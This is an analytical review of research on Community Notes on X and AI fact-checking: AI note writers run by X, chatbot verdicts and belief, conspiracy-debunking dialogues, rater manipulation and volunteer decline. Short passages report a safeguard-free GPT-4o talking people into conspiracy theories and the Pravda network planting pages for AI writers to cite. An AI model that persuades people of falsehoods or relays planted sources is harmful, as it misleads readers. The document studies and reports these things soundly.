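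In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) studied a larger set of posts, 237,677 in English from October 2022 to June 2024. They paired each post that had a displayed note with a similar post that had none, then subtracted the change in reposts of the unnoted posts from the change for the noted posts at the same age, a method called *difference-in-differences*. Between one and 12 hours after a note appeared, reposts were 62.0% lower than they would otherwise have been. The average reduction over a post's first 36 hours was only 15.3%.

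The two studies disagree less than 46% and 62% suggest. The effect in Chuai and colleagues' data grew from about 25% in the programme's first month to 70% in the last, and their estimates for the months that Slaughter and colleagues studied lie between 46% and 55%. Over a post's whole life, the gap between the studies is slightly larger than 15.3% and 11.6% suggest. The 15.3% is an average across posts, whereas the figure comparable with 11.6% is the 20% fall in total reposts, from a predicted 2,239 per post to 1,793.

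Both designs assume that noted posts would otherwise have behaved like the comparison posts. This could fail if raters approve a note just as word spreads that the claim is false, since reposts would then have dropped anyway. Slaughter and colleagues tested for this by pretending that each note had appeared an hour earlier. They found no effect during that hour, so a gradual decline is an unlikely explanation, but a sudden one could still explain the result. They also cite a randomised test by X, which avoids the problem. In that test, people who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the post. Total reposts can fall by more than that, because preventing one repost also prevents any that would have followed from it, and chains of reposts did become shorter after a note.

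All these data predate AI note writers, so applying them to AI notes means assuming that readers respond more to the text and its source than to who wrote it. Two patterns in Slaughter and colleagues' data bear on AI, although they are only correlations. Notes about altered pictures or video were associated with some of the largest drops in reposting, which is encouraging for corrections of AI fakes. Notes in simple language also did better than difficult ones (47.4% against 38.8%), and the AI notes in Li and Bakker's field test were harder to read than human ones. The effect could be weaker on Meta's apps, where critics complain that notes are small and partly hidden.

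Publishing notes faster would make more difference than either. Chuai and colleagues estimated that if every note had appeared two hours after the post, total reposts would have fallen by 53.1%.

### Authors delete posts but don't change their habits

A displayed note also encourages some authors to delete their post. X's data show whether a post was deleted but not when, so Chuai and colleagues compared posts whose notes scored just above and just below 0.40, the score a note needed for display. These posts should be much alike, except that readers can see the note on one group. The odds of deletion were 103.4% higher with a displayed note. Since 9.8% of posts without a displayed note were deleted, this implies a deletion rate of about 18% for posts with one.

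An author who deletes one post may not be more careful with the next. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared, or would have appeared, on one of their posts. They found no overall change in how much the accounts posted or in how many of their posts an OpenAI model classified as misleading.

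After receiving their first note, the quarter of accounts with the most misleading prior output increased their posting by 10.2% relative to similar accounts that had received no note. Their misleading posts rose by an estimated 8.3%, but that result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The account holders may have felt attacked and posted more in response, though the data can't show whether they noticed the note. Their audience may also have shrunk for a while, since reposts and replies per post fell in the first week. The study excludes accounts that X had suspended or their owners had closed before the researchers collected the data, and its notes date from before mid-2024.

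For defenders, this means that a successful note doesn't reduce the number of notes they will need later.

### What a chatbot's verdict does to belief

Renault and colleagues ran the closest test of how people react to chatbot checks on X, an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading a chatbot's fact-check made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in comparable studies. For a sense of scale, *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 14,000 Americans in which fact-checkers' warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28% and sharing by about 25%. Even among people who distrusted fact-checkers, sharing fell by more than 16%.

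Democrats and Republicans reacted differently when Renault and colleagues told them that an answer came from Grok, but showed no such split for Perplexity. Rand, one of the researchers, says that both trust in Grok and chatbot use divide along party lines. Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok for fact-checks, and Democrats were 16% more likely to use Perplexity. Rand sees a first sign of "different political tribes, different AI referees". But the chatbots don't simply side with their users, since both rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. If Republicans do trust Grok more, some of them may accept corrections from it that they would not accept from a newspaper.

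An older experiment found no significant benefit from AI fact-checks. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw only the headlines, some also saw verdicts from ChatGPT 3.5, and others also saw human fact-checks. The study measured *discernment*, the share of true headlines that participants believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines. ChatGPT's verdicts made no significant difference.

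ChatGPT 3.5, which could not search the web, correctly labelled 90% of false headlines as false but only 15% of true headlines as true. It labelled 20% of the true headlines as false and gave uncertain answers about the rest. Participants' belief in true headlines fell by 12.8 points when it labelled them false, and their belief in false headlines rose by 9.1 points when its answer was uncertain. Some participants perhaps took the uncertainty as a sign that the headline might be true.

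*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* repeated the exercise in 2026 with 705 Americans and a GPT-5.1 chatbot that could search the web. Participants rated their trust in a headline from 1 to 5, discussed it with the chatbot, and rated it again. In one of the two studies, the researchers assigned participants a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of the chatbot in turn. In the other, participants chose which version to use.

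| Headline | Bot's verdict | Change in trust, assigned bots | Change in trust, chosen bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust in it about as much as a right verdict raised trust. The bot's overall effect therefore depends on how often it is right. This may explain why the two experiments came out so differently, since people seem to have been willing to follow a chatbot in both. ChatGPT 3.5 labelled 15% of true headlines correctly and 20% wrongly. If we apply the changes in trust for assigned bots to those rates, and ignore its unsure answers, the average change is 0.15 × 0.93 − 0.20 × 0.96 = −0.05, or practically nothing. The newer bots labelled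 between 80% and 91% of true headlines correctly. With 85% right and, say, 10% wrong, the average change is +0.7.

The newer test favoured the bots, though, because the researchers took the false headlines from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and told the bots to cite such sites where possible. No comparison group rated the headlines twice without a bot, so some of the change may have come from participants doing what they thought the researchers expected. The same willingness to follow chatbots would do more damage with new rumours, because chatbots make more mistakes about them.

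### Conversations with people who believe conspiracy theories

People usually hold weak opinions about the headlines that fact-checkers rate. Conspiracy theories are a harder test of corrections, because many psychologists think they meet a need in believers and so resist evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the specific evidence each person gave. Belief fell by about 20% on average, for instance from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and the effect lasted at least two months. A fall of that size leaves many participants still believing the theory, but less firmly.

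*Just the facts* later compared eight versions of the conversation among 1,297 people to find what caused the effect, which persisted through most of the changes. According to Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, such variations showed that relevant facts and evidence were key to the effect. That would make the conversations less effective during breaking news, when there are few facts to offer.

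They tested this within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and within days of the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All 1,514 participants held conspiratorial views about one of the events. Some discussed their theory with a chatbot, some read a list of the known facts, and others talked to a chatbot about something unrelated.

| Fall in belief, on a 100-point scale | Trump attempt | Kirk killing |
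|---|---|---|
| Conversation, compared with an unrelated chat | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Conversation, compared with the list of facts | 5.6 | 6.5 |

The list of facts alone therefore had an effect of only about a point. A crowd note is much closer to that list than to a conversation, although the list was general and a note answers one post. After the assassination attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was public about the gunman's motives, the chatbot relied less on evidence than it does when discussing old conspiracy theories. It more often urged caution while the facts were unclear, asked questions and recommended credible sources. It did not increase trust in the official account, perhaps because there wasn't yet a clear one.

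Evidence is mixed on whether people carry this scepticism over to later events. Two months later, after a second attempt on Trump's life, people who had been through the debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that the truth would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, participants were no less inclined to see a conspiracy behind a mass shooting in Michigan, though they scored 3.3 points lower on conspiracy beliefs in general.

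A chatbot can also talk people into a conspiracy theory. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a correction could undo that. The first of its experiments recruited 1,092 people who were unsure about a theory. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favour. The researchers then told the people it had misled that they had been deceived, and had a chatbot rebut each false claim. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Few corrections in ordinary life are so thorough. These participants were also corrected within minutes, while someone who reads a note on X has usually had hours to get used to the false version.

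In the last experiment, which used four leading models from early 2026, 1,272 participants also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. They did not publish the posts, but said how likely they would be to share them. After a debunking conversation, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one against it rose by 22. Conversations promoting the theory increased support in posts by at most nine points. Debunking made people less willing to share the theory even when it had not reduced their belief in it.

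Slaughter and colleagues warn that people on X may repost less after a note because they don't want to be seen endorsing the post, whatever they privately think. The experiment suggests this does happen, so a 46% fall in reposts probably overstates the change in belief. Slaughter and colleagues also cite an internal analysis by X in which people who saw a note agreed less with the post, so the notes probably had some effect on belief too.

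### Whom readers trust

If people regard AI as impartial, labelling a correction "AI" might make it more convincing. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* cites earlier research in which warnings attributed to AI worked better than others on people with little trust in news organisations. LSE USAPP's *AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025) suggests something similar, based on an experiment that measured how 1,450 Republicans engaged with simulated posts endorsing statements by Trump, most of them false. Engagement may differ from belief, however.

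Other experiments suggest that the AI label isn't what persuades people. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the conversations worked even when participants thought the AI was a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed despite people perceiving them as AI. Most likely, people are persuaded mainly by the evidence in the answer, while the label helps with some audiences and hurts with others. A brand such as Grok, with an owner and a political reputation, could matter more than the word "AI".

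Political slant had little effect in the GPT-5.1 experiment. Participants mostly noticed which way the two bots leaned, but even a bot from the other side moved their trust in the direction of its verdict. Slant made no difference to how well the bots reduced trust in false headlines. It mattered only when a true headline was unwelcome to the participant's own side, in which case a politically distant bot raised trust less than a moderate one did.

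General trust in AI can make people more receptive to both fact-checks and falsehoods. In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, whether the chatbot argued for or against the conspiracy theory. Frequent users of AI changed their beliefs less in both cases.

Explanations help when people write the corrections. *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths* (Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies from 2022 to 2025 and cites evidence that readers trust a crowd note more than a flag that only marks a post as misleading. Readers can judge the reason a note gives and follow its link, whereas with a flag they have to trust whoever put it there. Explanations should also help AI notes and chatbot checks, as long as the explanations are right.

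People don't automatically trust crowds more than experts. Glauser reports on a study by Cameron Martel of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues that found both Democrats and Republicans preferred expert fact-checkers to laypeople. A lay jury could match or beat the experts if it was large and politically balanced and had discussed the matter. X's system meets only some of these conditions, because raters mostly judge notes on their own. Readers who don't know about the bridging algorithm also have no reason to trust a note because of it.

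Brandtzaeg and colleagues rated both kinds of fact-checking on three criteria:

| | Trust | Scale | Impact on beliefs and sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional fact-checks | Moderate | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| Crowd notes | Moderate | High | Moderate |

Neither was strong on all three. The review describes professionals as generally more trusted, but the difference was too small to show up in its ratings. Three researchers settled each rating by discussion and did not formally test whether they would have agreed independently, so the categories are rough. Thirteen of the 21 studies concerned X's notes, and the review left out studies that dealt only with automated detection. It recommends combining crowds, for speed, with professionals who review the posts that matter most. That is sensible, but few of the studies tested such a combination, and the ratings don't show how AI-written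 notes would compare.

### People who choose to ask

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided who would see a correction. On X, a reader has to doubt a post, remember that Grok is available and ask it. Readers who do this may be easier to persuade than average because they already have doubts. But most requests to Grok come in the middle of a conversation between users, and some of those users probably want support in an argument. An unwelcome answer may have little effect on them.

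In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment with ChatGPT 3.5, one group could choose whether to click to see the chatbot's verdicts on headlines. About half the participants opened nearly all the verdicts, and the rest opened only a few. When ChatGPT had correctly called a headline false, participants who opened the verdict were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who did not. This difference doesn't show that the verdicts increased belief, because participants chose whether to look. People may click on stories they already find plausible, or those who click a lot may be more trusting in general. Participants who had to look at the same verdicts showed no such increase.

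The GPT-5.1 experiment required people to use a bot but let them choose which one. Among liberals, 89% picked the left-leaning version, and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Correct verdicts moved trust slightly more than they had with assigned bots, so letting people choose their fact-checker didn't make the facts less effective. But both bots were fairly accurate, and the result may not hold for a bot that people like for its politics but that is often wrong.

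The conspiracy experiments have a similar limit. Paid participants talked to a chatbot that was instructed to change their minds. A believer at home has little reason to start such a conversation and can leave as soon as they dislike a reply. The 20% fall in belief is therefore an estimate of what the method could do for the people it reaches, and the experiments don't show how many people that would be.

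### Doubts about true posts

Seeing many corrections could make people suspicious of everything, including what is true. The clearest evidence comes from cases where a fact-checker wrongly marks true items as false. People then trust those items less, which researchers call the *tainted truth effect*. It appeared with both ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-5.1. An "unverifiable" verdict also reduced trust in true headlines in one of the two GPT-5.1 studies, but not in the other.

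Correct verdicts increased trust in true headlines by about a point out of five. Chatbot checks have an advantage over crowd notes because they can confirm that a post is accurate. A programme that only announces errors might teach people to doubt more and more, but we can't tell from these experiments, because participants received verdicts on the headlines they rated and did not go on to rate true posts that nobody had checked. Corrections seldom seem to backfire by strengthening the false belief, according to Brandtzaeg and colleagues.

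Notes could also do harm, because people who are used to seeing them may take a false post without one to be true. Some experiments with warnings have found this *implied truth effect*, but Slaughter and colleagues could not test for it on X, and its size there is unknown. Even a small effect could matter when few misleading posts get notes. Suppose one misleading post in ten gets a note in time, the note reduces belief by 28%, as professional labels did, and all ten posts have the same audience and are equally believable. If belief in the other nine rose by just over 3%, that would cancel the benefit.

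## Who controls the AI note writers, and can they be manipulated?

X identifies note writers only by randomly assigned bird names such as Zesty Walnut Grackle, so readers can check a note's source but can't tell who wrote it. This matters more now that one company writes more than half of all Helpful notes. Indicator found that in 2024 the most productive 7.5% of writers produced half of them. At least 30,000 people were writing notes each month, so that group included more than 2,000 people.

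### From one visible note in ten to more than half

| Period | AI writers counted | Share of Helpful notes |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 (CJR) | Eight accounts | 5–10% a day |
| September 2025 to March 2026 (R Street) | 24 accounts | 13.9% |
| First three weeks of May 2026 (Indicator) | Eight accounts | 50.3% |
| June 2026 (Miller and colleagues) | X's own accounts | 52% |
| September 2026 (DiResta and Mantzarlis) | Six accounts run by X | 55% |

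The 13.9% is an average over seven months of fast growth, so the jump to May was less sudden than it looks. Growth was still faster than R Street expected. It thought AI might write 10% to 20% of all proposed notes by mid-2026, but X's Community Writer alone proposed 41% in June.

### How X's ownership became known

For most of this time, outsiders did not know who ran the leading accounts. In May, Indicator said they belonged to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". R Street said it could not determine who the operators were. It still opposed state AI laws, arguing that they would burden the small operators, often individuals, behind the most productive AI writers, though its data could not support that description.

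X voluntarily disclosed its role around the start of October 2026, but its accounts had already been writing most of the visible notes for months. Miller and colleagues, who work for SpaceXAI, the company that develops Grok, published their paper on the Community Writer, along with code that lists the accounts it has used. Jay Baxter, one of the paper's authors, also posted a thread about it. On 16 October, DiResta and Mantzarlis reported that six of these accounts had written more than 90% of all AI notes in September.

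Outsiders could not make such a count for Meta's apps, because Meta releases far less data than X.

### X's advantages, and its reply

DiResta and Mantzarlis argue that X has taken back much of the power it gave to users, and they think X's own AI note writers have built-in advantages over others. X runs its own models on its own computers and can search posts on X for free, which helps because those posts are among the most cited sources in notes. Outside developers have to pay to run models and to search posts. DiResta, who runs a competing AI writer, describes this as "paying to correct the lies that other people get paid to post".

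X can also train Grok on the notes that raters have approved. Its terms forbid outsiders to use its content or programming interfaces to train a large general-purpose model, according to Miller and colleagues, so a competitor would have trouble building an equivalent of CN Grok. X also uses several accounts at once, which in June submitted notes on about 1,430 posts a day, nearly three times the 500 notes that the rules allow a single account. Other developers may run several accounts too, if they can afford the computing.

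X says its AI note writer follows the public rules. Miller and colleagues explain that the writer runs separately from X's internal systems, gets posts and ratings only through the public interface, and faces the same entry test and quota as any other AI writer. Its notes go through the same scoring, and users' ratings decide which ones appear.

This is a good answer to any suspicion of secret access. Critics also mention X's use of real-time ratings, which help it withdraw weak notes early, but any AI writer can get these once it has 100 more Helpful notes than Not Helpful ones within 90 days. The MIT writer, on a small research budget, was about 193 ahead after three months. The reply doesn't address the difference in costs, though, and X also writes the rules it follows. It sets the quotas, decides how posts enter the feeds and chooses which notes to bring to raters' attention. A change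 to any of these could favour its own accounts even if it applied to everyone.

Raters have some control because they can reject a note, but they can't override the Community Writer's decision not to write one. In July 2025 Keith Coleman promised that AI would never rate notes, because models "make mistakes, they hallucinate things, they can be biased", according to TheWrap's *X Says AI Will Create, But Never Rate, Community Notes*. X has more reason to keep that promise now that it writes most of the notes itself. R Street has since recommended AI raters whose votes would count for less than people's.

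### One family of models

The Community Writer uses versions of Grok to draft notes and to filter them. Suppose five AI writers each overlook one misleading post in five. If they overlook posts independently of one another, all five will miss about one misleading post in 3,000. If all five run on one model and share its blind spots, they could all miss the same one in five. A reader who asks Grok to check a note may get the same mistake again.

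The choice of posts can also favour some languages over others. The Notable Post Model, which learns from past Helpful notes, takes a post's language into account. Indicator (2025) reported that Japanese-language contributors are far more likely than average to have their notes rated helpful. The model may therefore learn to favour posts in Japanese. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* cites a fact-checker in Southeast Asia who said that notes rarely appeared on X there. If a language has few raters, and therefore few Helpful notes, a model that learns from those notes will tend to select few posts in that language.

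Elon Musk controls both X and Grok and takes sides in politics. According to DiResta, he helped spread the false allegations about the Los Angeles vote count. He has also accused Community Notes of being "gamed by governments & legacy media". In mid-2025 he called Grok's sourcing "terrible" and promised to overhaul it. Social Media Today speculated at the time that X might restrict AI note writers to data from Grok. Developers have remained free to use other companies' models, as nathanpmyoung did with Claude. But X's own accounts write nine in ten AI notes, so Musk could change most of them just by retraining Grok.

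There is no direct evidence that this has happened. The best-known finding of a political imbalance is that notes label Republicans' posts more often than Democrats' (Mantzarlis, 2025, *Turns out Community Notes are also "biased"*), and it was reported before X allowed AI writers. One party's supporters may post more misleading claims, so the imbalance doesn't prove unfairness. It is also the opposite of what Musk's critics fear. Raters also complain of bias less often with AI notes than with human ones.

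A slant in which posts the Community Writer leaves without notes would be much harder to detect. To check for one, researchers could take false posts from both parties that professionals had already debunked, possibly including posts by Musk, match them for popularity and language, and compare how often X's accounts proposed a note. Nobody seems to have published such a test. X's open code would help only partly, because it includes the models' instructions but doesn't show what they learned in training. The public record of notes also leaves out drafts that the filters discard.

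### Organised raters and planted sources

The best-documented attempt to manipulate Community Notes involved people rather than AI. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* identified five accounts that worked together during the 2024 British election to get corrections removed from posts by then-Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservative accounts. The 84 posts they targeted lost visible notes more often than usual. Indicator could not establish who was behind the accounts. The group's success is hard to measure because some notes survived its efforts and it was sometimes right that a correction was unwarranted.

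Researchers at Indiana University concluded from a simulation using artificial data that a small minority of hostile raters could suppress accurate notes. Real attackers would have to avoid X's checks on raters. But ratings on X do come disproportionately from a few people. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), by Nudo and colleagues, analysed the public record from 2021 to 2025 and found that this concentration grew before levelling off. Very active raters need not be partisan or organised, but they have more influence over which notes appear. They probably also have more influence over future drafts, because X trains CN Grok on what raters have found helpful.

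AI writers also create a new target for manipulation, the web pages they search. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network seems to publish mainly for machines to read. ActiveFence's *Hijacking Community Notes* examined 2,018 social media posts that promoted the network's articles. Of these, 156 had notes, and 12% of those notes supported the Pravda content instead of correcting it. This shows that the network's claims can get into notes as well as posts, but the sample is small and ActiveFence sells protection against such campaigns. The figure also doesn't show whether an AI wrote any of the notes or whether planted pages misled the note writers.

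Developers can reduce this risk by limiting the sources an AI writer may use. *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, by alexmahadevan, describes a bot that writes a note only if it finds an existing professional fact-check of the same claim. It discards any draft in which the model has added a web address of its own. Planted pages would have little effect on such a bot, but it cannot write a note about a new rumour until a professional has fact-checked it.

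For AI writers without such limits, the raters are the main safeguard. Steve Nowottny, the editor of Full Fact, told Indicator that Community Notes are "a fragile safeguard at best", since partisan opposition can hide useful notes even if nobody organises it.

### Is AI driving the volunteers away?

The system needs people to rate notes and to write those that AI misses. Early evidence suggested that AI writers were not discouraging them, since R Street's monthly count of human-written notes held steady while AI output grew. The lowest count, about 54,000, appears to be for March 2026, but the data for that month end on the 23rd. At the same rate, the full month would have had about 73,000 notes.

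Indicator found that the number of notes in the first ten months of 2025 was 26% lower than a year earlier, while the number of people writing at least one note a month was 8.4% lower. Together, these figures imply that the average active author wrote about a fifth fewer notes. The fall coincided with the growing popularity of Grok on X that spring. Its instant answers give users less reason to spend half an hour researching a note.

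But the timing is weak evidence that Grok caused the decline. The comparison year, 2024, had an American presidential election, which probably brought in extra notes. Users also mostly asked Grok about posts for which nobody had requested a note. AI note writers can't be the main cause either, since X admitted the first one only in September 2025. Contributor retention had also begun to fall before then. According to Indicator, 63% of people who wrote their first note in the first half of 2023 were still contributing six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

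One possible reason is that writers are discouraged when their notes aren't published. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), by Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, tested whether people are more likely to write again if X publishes their first note. People who write good first notes may be keener anyway, so the researchers used the method Chuai and colleagues applied to deleted posts, comparing writers whose first note scored just above the display threshold with those whose note fell just short. Publication raised the likelihood of writing another note by 5%.

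That effect is too small to explain much of the decline. The share of notes that X displayed fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. If first notes followed the same trend, about five more in every hundred new authors missed the encouragement of having their note displayed. A 5% effect on those five lowers the overall return rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point, while the share of new authors who wrote again within four months fell from 67% to 54% over roughly the same period. Even if AI notes crowded out every remaining human note, the loss from this effect would be less than half a point. Volunteers might still leave for other reasons, such as feeling that nobody needs them.

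More recent figures suggest that people write fewer of the notes that readers see. For every 100 new notes X displayed a day just before it admitted AI writers, it displayed 186 a year later, according to Miller and colleagues. X's six accounts wrote 55% of Helpful notes that September, or about 102 of the 186, which leaves at most 84 for everyone else. Human Helpful notes therefore fell by at least 16%. R Street's reassuring count ended in March, before AI writers produced half of the visible notes. Some volunteers may have stopped writing, while others may have seen a good AI note and decided not to add another. Skipping those posts would be a sensible use of their time if they turned to posts that AI had missed, but nobody has shown that they do.

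Losing raters would be worse, because AI can't replace them under X's rules. R Street points out that the main reward for rating well is permission to write notes, which is worth less if AI usually writes the note first. Miller and colleagues think volunteers may instead stay longer, because ratings on the Community Writer's notes more often lead to a published note, but they offer no data on whether volunteers do.

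### The reporting that AI notes depend on

AI writers also need people to establish the facts. In R Street's data, every AI note had at least one link, compared with 87.8% of human notes. The most common sources included Reuters, the BBC, the Associated Press and fact-checkers such as Snopes, AFP and PolitiFact. AI writers cited American statistical agencies more often than people did.

R Street estimates that AI notes provided the equivalent of $577,000 to $3.4 million of professional fact-checking labour over seven months, assuming that each note would have taken a professional between 20 minutes and two hours. But the estimate covers all 31,464 AI notes, and X displayed fewer than a fifth of them. The same method gives about $104,000 to $625,000 for the 5,673 notes that reached Helpful status. The estimate also doesn't deduct anything for the reporting that the notes link to, which others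 paid for.

*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) warns that Meta's decision to end its American partnerships endangers fact-checking organisations' finances, and with them their ability to keep up with misinformation. It also objects to the idea that crowd notes and professional fact-checks are alternatives. A platform that stops paying fact-checkers because notes seem cheaper may also be removing evidence that the notes rely on. The damage would take time to appear and would affect notes on new claims first, because old fact-checks remain online and still answer recurring rumours.

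Official sources can disappear as well. DiResta says that CISA's Rumor Control website is the reason President Trump fired the agency's director, Chris Krebs.

### What fact-checkers want

For *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts interviewed 29 fact-checkers whose organisations operate in 41 countries. Many liked the principle of crowd notes, and some followed them to see which claims were spreading or to find early leads. But one called the notes "a good idea that has been badly implemented", and interviewees complained of slow publication, anonymous authors and the lack of common standards.

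They were similarly divided about AI. Most already used it, for instance to transcribe recordings or find earlier fact-checks, and they expected it to help with drafting notes. They also knew from their own work that it invents sources and sounds confident when it is wrong. One worried that AI gets local questions wrong because companies develop it in one part of the world for use everywhere. The interviews took place between May and September 2025, before X had admitted more than a few AI writers, so their views on AI notes were mostly predictions based on other tools.

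Many of the fact-checkers wanted volunteers to deal quickly with simple cases, such as an old picture presented as new, and professionals to investigate disputed or dangerous claims. Bozkurt and colleagues turned this into a model in which AI makes the first assessment of each post and decides who should review it. This would give AI considerable power even if people wrote every verdict. On X, for example, Grok might decide which claims were serious enough for a professional to review.

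Someone also has to pay the professionals in this model. Bozkurt and colleagues say the platforms should contribute, but Meta, once the main funder, has been reducing its support.

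## Does AI help correction more than deception?

The same AI model can write a rumour or the note that corrects it, so better models help both sides. The *offence-defence balance* is the relative advantage of attackers and defenders. In persuasion, it favours deception if an hour or a dollar spent on a false claim changes more minds than the same amount spent on correcting it changes back. Defenders can't always improve their tools without helping attackers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of software that detects security flaws, which attackers can also use.

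### When both sides invest more

Military scholars have often described the balance as a fixed ratio, such as three dollars of attack for every dollar of defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked how it changes when both sides increase their investment. In one of their models, a program has *N* unknown flaws. An attacker finds *a* of them and a defender finds and repairs *d*, each at random. The attacker can then expect to exploit

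usable flaws = *a* × (*N* − *d*) ÷ *N*.

If there are ten flaws and each side finds two, the attacker can expect to find 1.6 that the defender has missed and that are therefore still usable. That number rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, falls back to 1.6 if each finds eight, and reaches zero if both find all ten. More investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

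Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern in other conflicts under certain conditions. Two of these conditions are that a full defence at one point stops the attack there, and that defenders can eventually cover every point. Corrections don't fit either condition well. People still share a post after it gets a note, and many have already shared it by then. Defenders also can't cover every possible rumour the way they might fix the limited number of flaws in a program, because people can always invent another.

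Persuasion may be closer to missile defence, where Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growth on both sides to keep helping the attacker. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping its missile, an average of five missiles get through when ten face ten interceptors, and ten get through when 20 face 20. Likewise, if false posts and notes both double, the share of false posts with a note stays the same, but the number without one doubles.

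However, readers don't have twice as much time to read them, so the harm may grow more slowly than the number of falsehoods.

Repetition helps defenders too. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that defenders gain when both sides tend to find the same flaws. The equivalent in persuasion is a new post that repeats a claim somebody has already checked. Once one note was approved, most of the 605 posts about James Talarico's supposed hospital stay would be repeats of this kind.

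All this assumes that defenders invest, a condition that *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) stresses for cybersecurity. Meta has stopped paying fact-checkers in the United States. On X, spending more on AI-drafted notes achieves little unless volunteers rate them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that finding ways to help the defence is more useful than deciding which side is ahead. For corrections, a simple calculation can show where help would matter most.

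### How much harmful sharing do notes prevent?

The share of harmful sharing that notes prevent is roughly

share of exposure on posts that get a note × part still to come when the note appears × reduction in that part.

In Wack and Warren's sample, posts with a displayed note received 5.3% of the likes, which can serve as a proxy for exposure. If we assume that half of the sharing happens after the note appears, and that the note reduces it by 46%, as Slaughter and colleagues found for reposts, notes would prevent about 1.2% of harmful sharing (0.053 × 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.012), or one repost in 82.

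The coverage figure is probably too low, because Wack and Warren found that Grok judged about half of the posts with a clear verdict to be true, whether they counted posts or likes. The timing assumption is probably too generous, because the posts that Slaughter and colleagues studied had only a quarter of their reposts still to come. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Calculation | Harmful sharing prevented |
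|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5.3% × 50% × 46% | 1.2% |
| Coverage of posts that Grok rated false | 11.1% × 50% × 46% | 2.6% |
| Coverage of posts that AFP debunked | 20.5% × 50% × 46% | 4.7% |
| A note on every misleading post | 100% × 50% × 46% | 23% |
| Only a quarter of sharing still to come | 5.3% × 25% × 46% | 0.6% |
| Notes appear at once | 5.3% × 100% × 46% | 2.4% |
| Weaker effect, as in X's pilot tests | 5.3% × 50% × 25% | 0.7% |
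| Stronger effect, as Chuai and colleagues found | 5.3% × 50% × 62% | 1.6% |
| Nobody reposts after seeing a note | 5.3% × 50% × 100% | 2.7% |

Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the result, so the one with the most room to grow matters most. That is coverage, provided that the extra notes go on posts people see. Most misleading posts have no note, so the result would stay below 3% even if notes appeared instantly or stopped all later reposts. Speed probably comes next. If only a quarter of the sharing is left when notes appear, instant notes would prevent four times as much, whereas perfectly effective notes would prevent only about twice as much.

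AI writers mainly improve coverage. They raised the number of posts with a Helpful note by 72%, on the most generous reading of X's figures for June 2026. An increase of that size would raise the figure in the example from 1.2% to 2.1%. But if AI made harmful sharing 1% more common, that would cancel the gain. The European surveys of false posts could not detect a change that small, so we can't tell from them which effect is larger.

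Changing how X selects notes could help about as much as writing more of them. *Needs More Ratings* proposes displaying a note once its ratings on eight measures are at least as strong as those of several notes X displayed earlier. Of 857,256 past notes, the rule would have displayed 35,945 that X did not. When both systems accepted a note, the rule did so a median of 0.9 hours sooner. Raters chosen to represent X's wider pool found the additional notes about as helpful as those that only X's system displayed.

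If X displayed 9% of the notes in that period, adding these would have increased the number of displayed notes by 47%. Together with the earlier approvals, this would raise the 1.2% to about 2%, assuming the extra notes went on equally popular posts that had no note. The rule missed about a quarter of the notes that X displayed, so the estimate holds only if X runs the rule alongside its present system.

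### What the calculation leaves out

The model treats each post separately and counts only reposts after a note appears. It doesn't account for authors deleting their posts. About 18% of posts with a displayed note disappear, compared with 10% of similar posts without one. If those extra deletions happened as soon as the note appeared, they would raise the note's effect from 46% to about 51% and the total from 1.2% to 1.3%.

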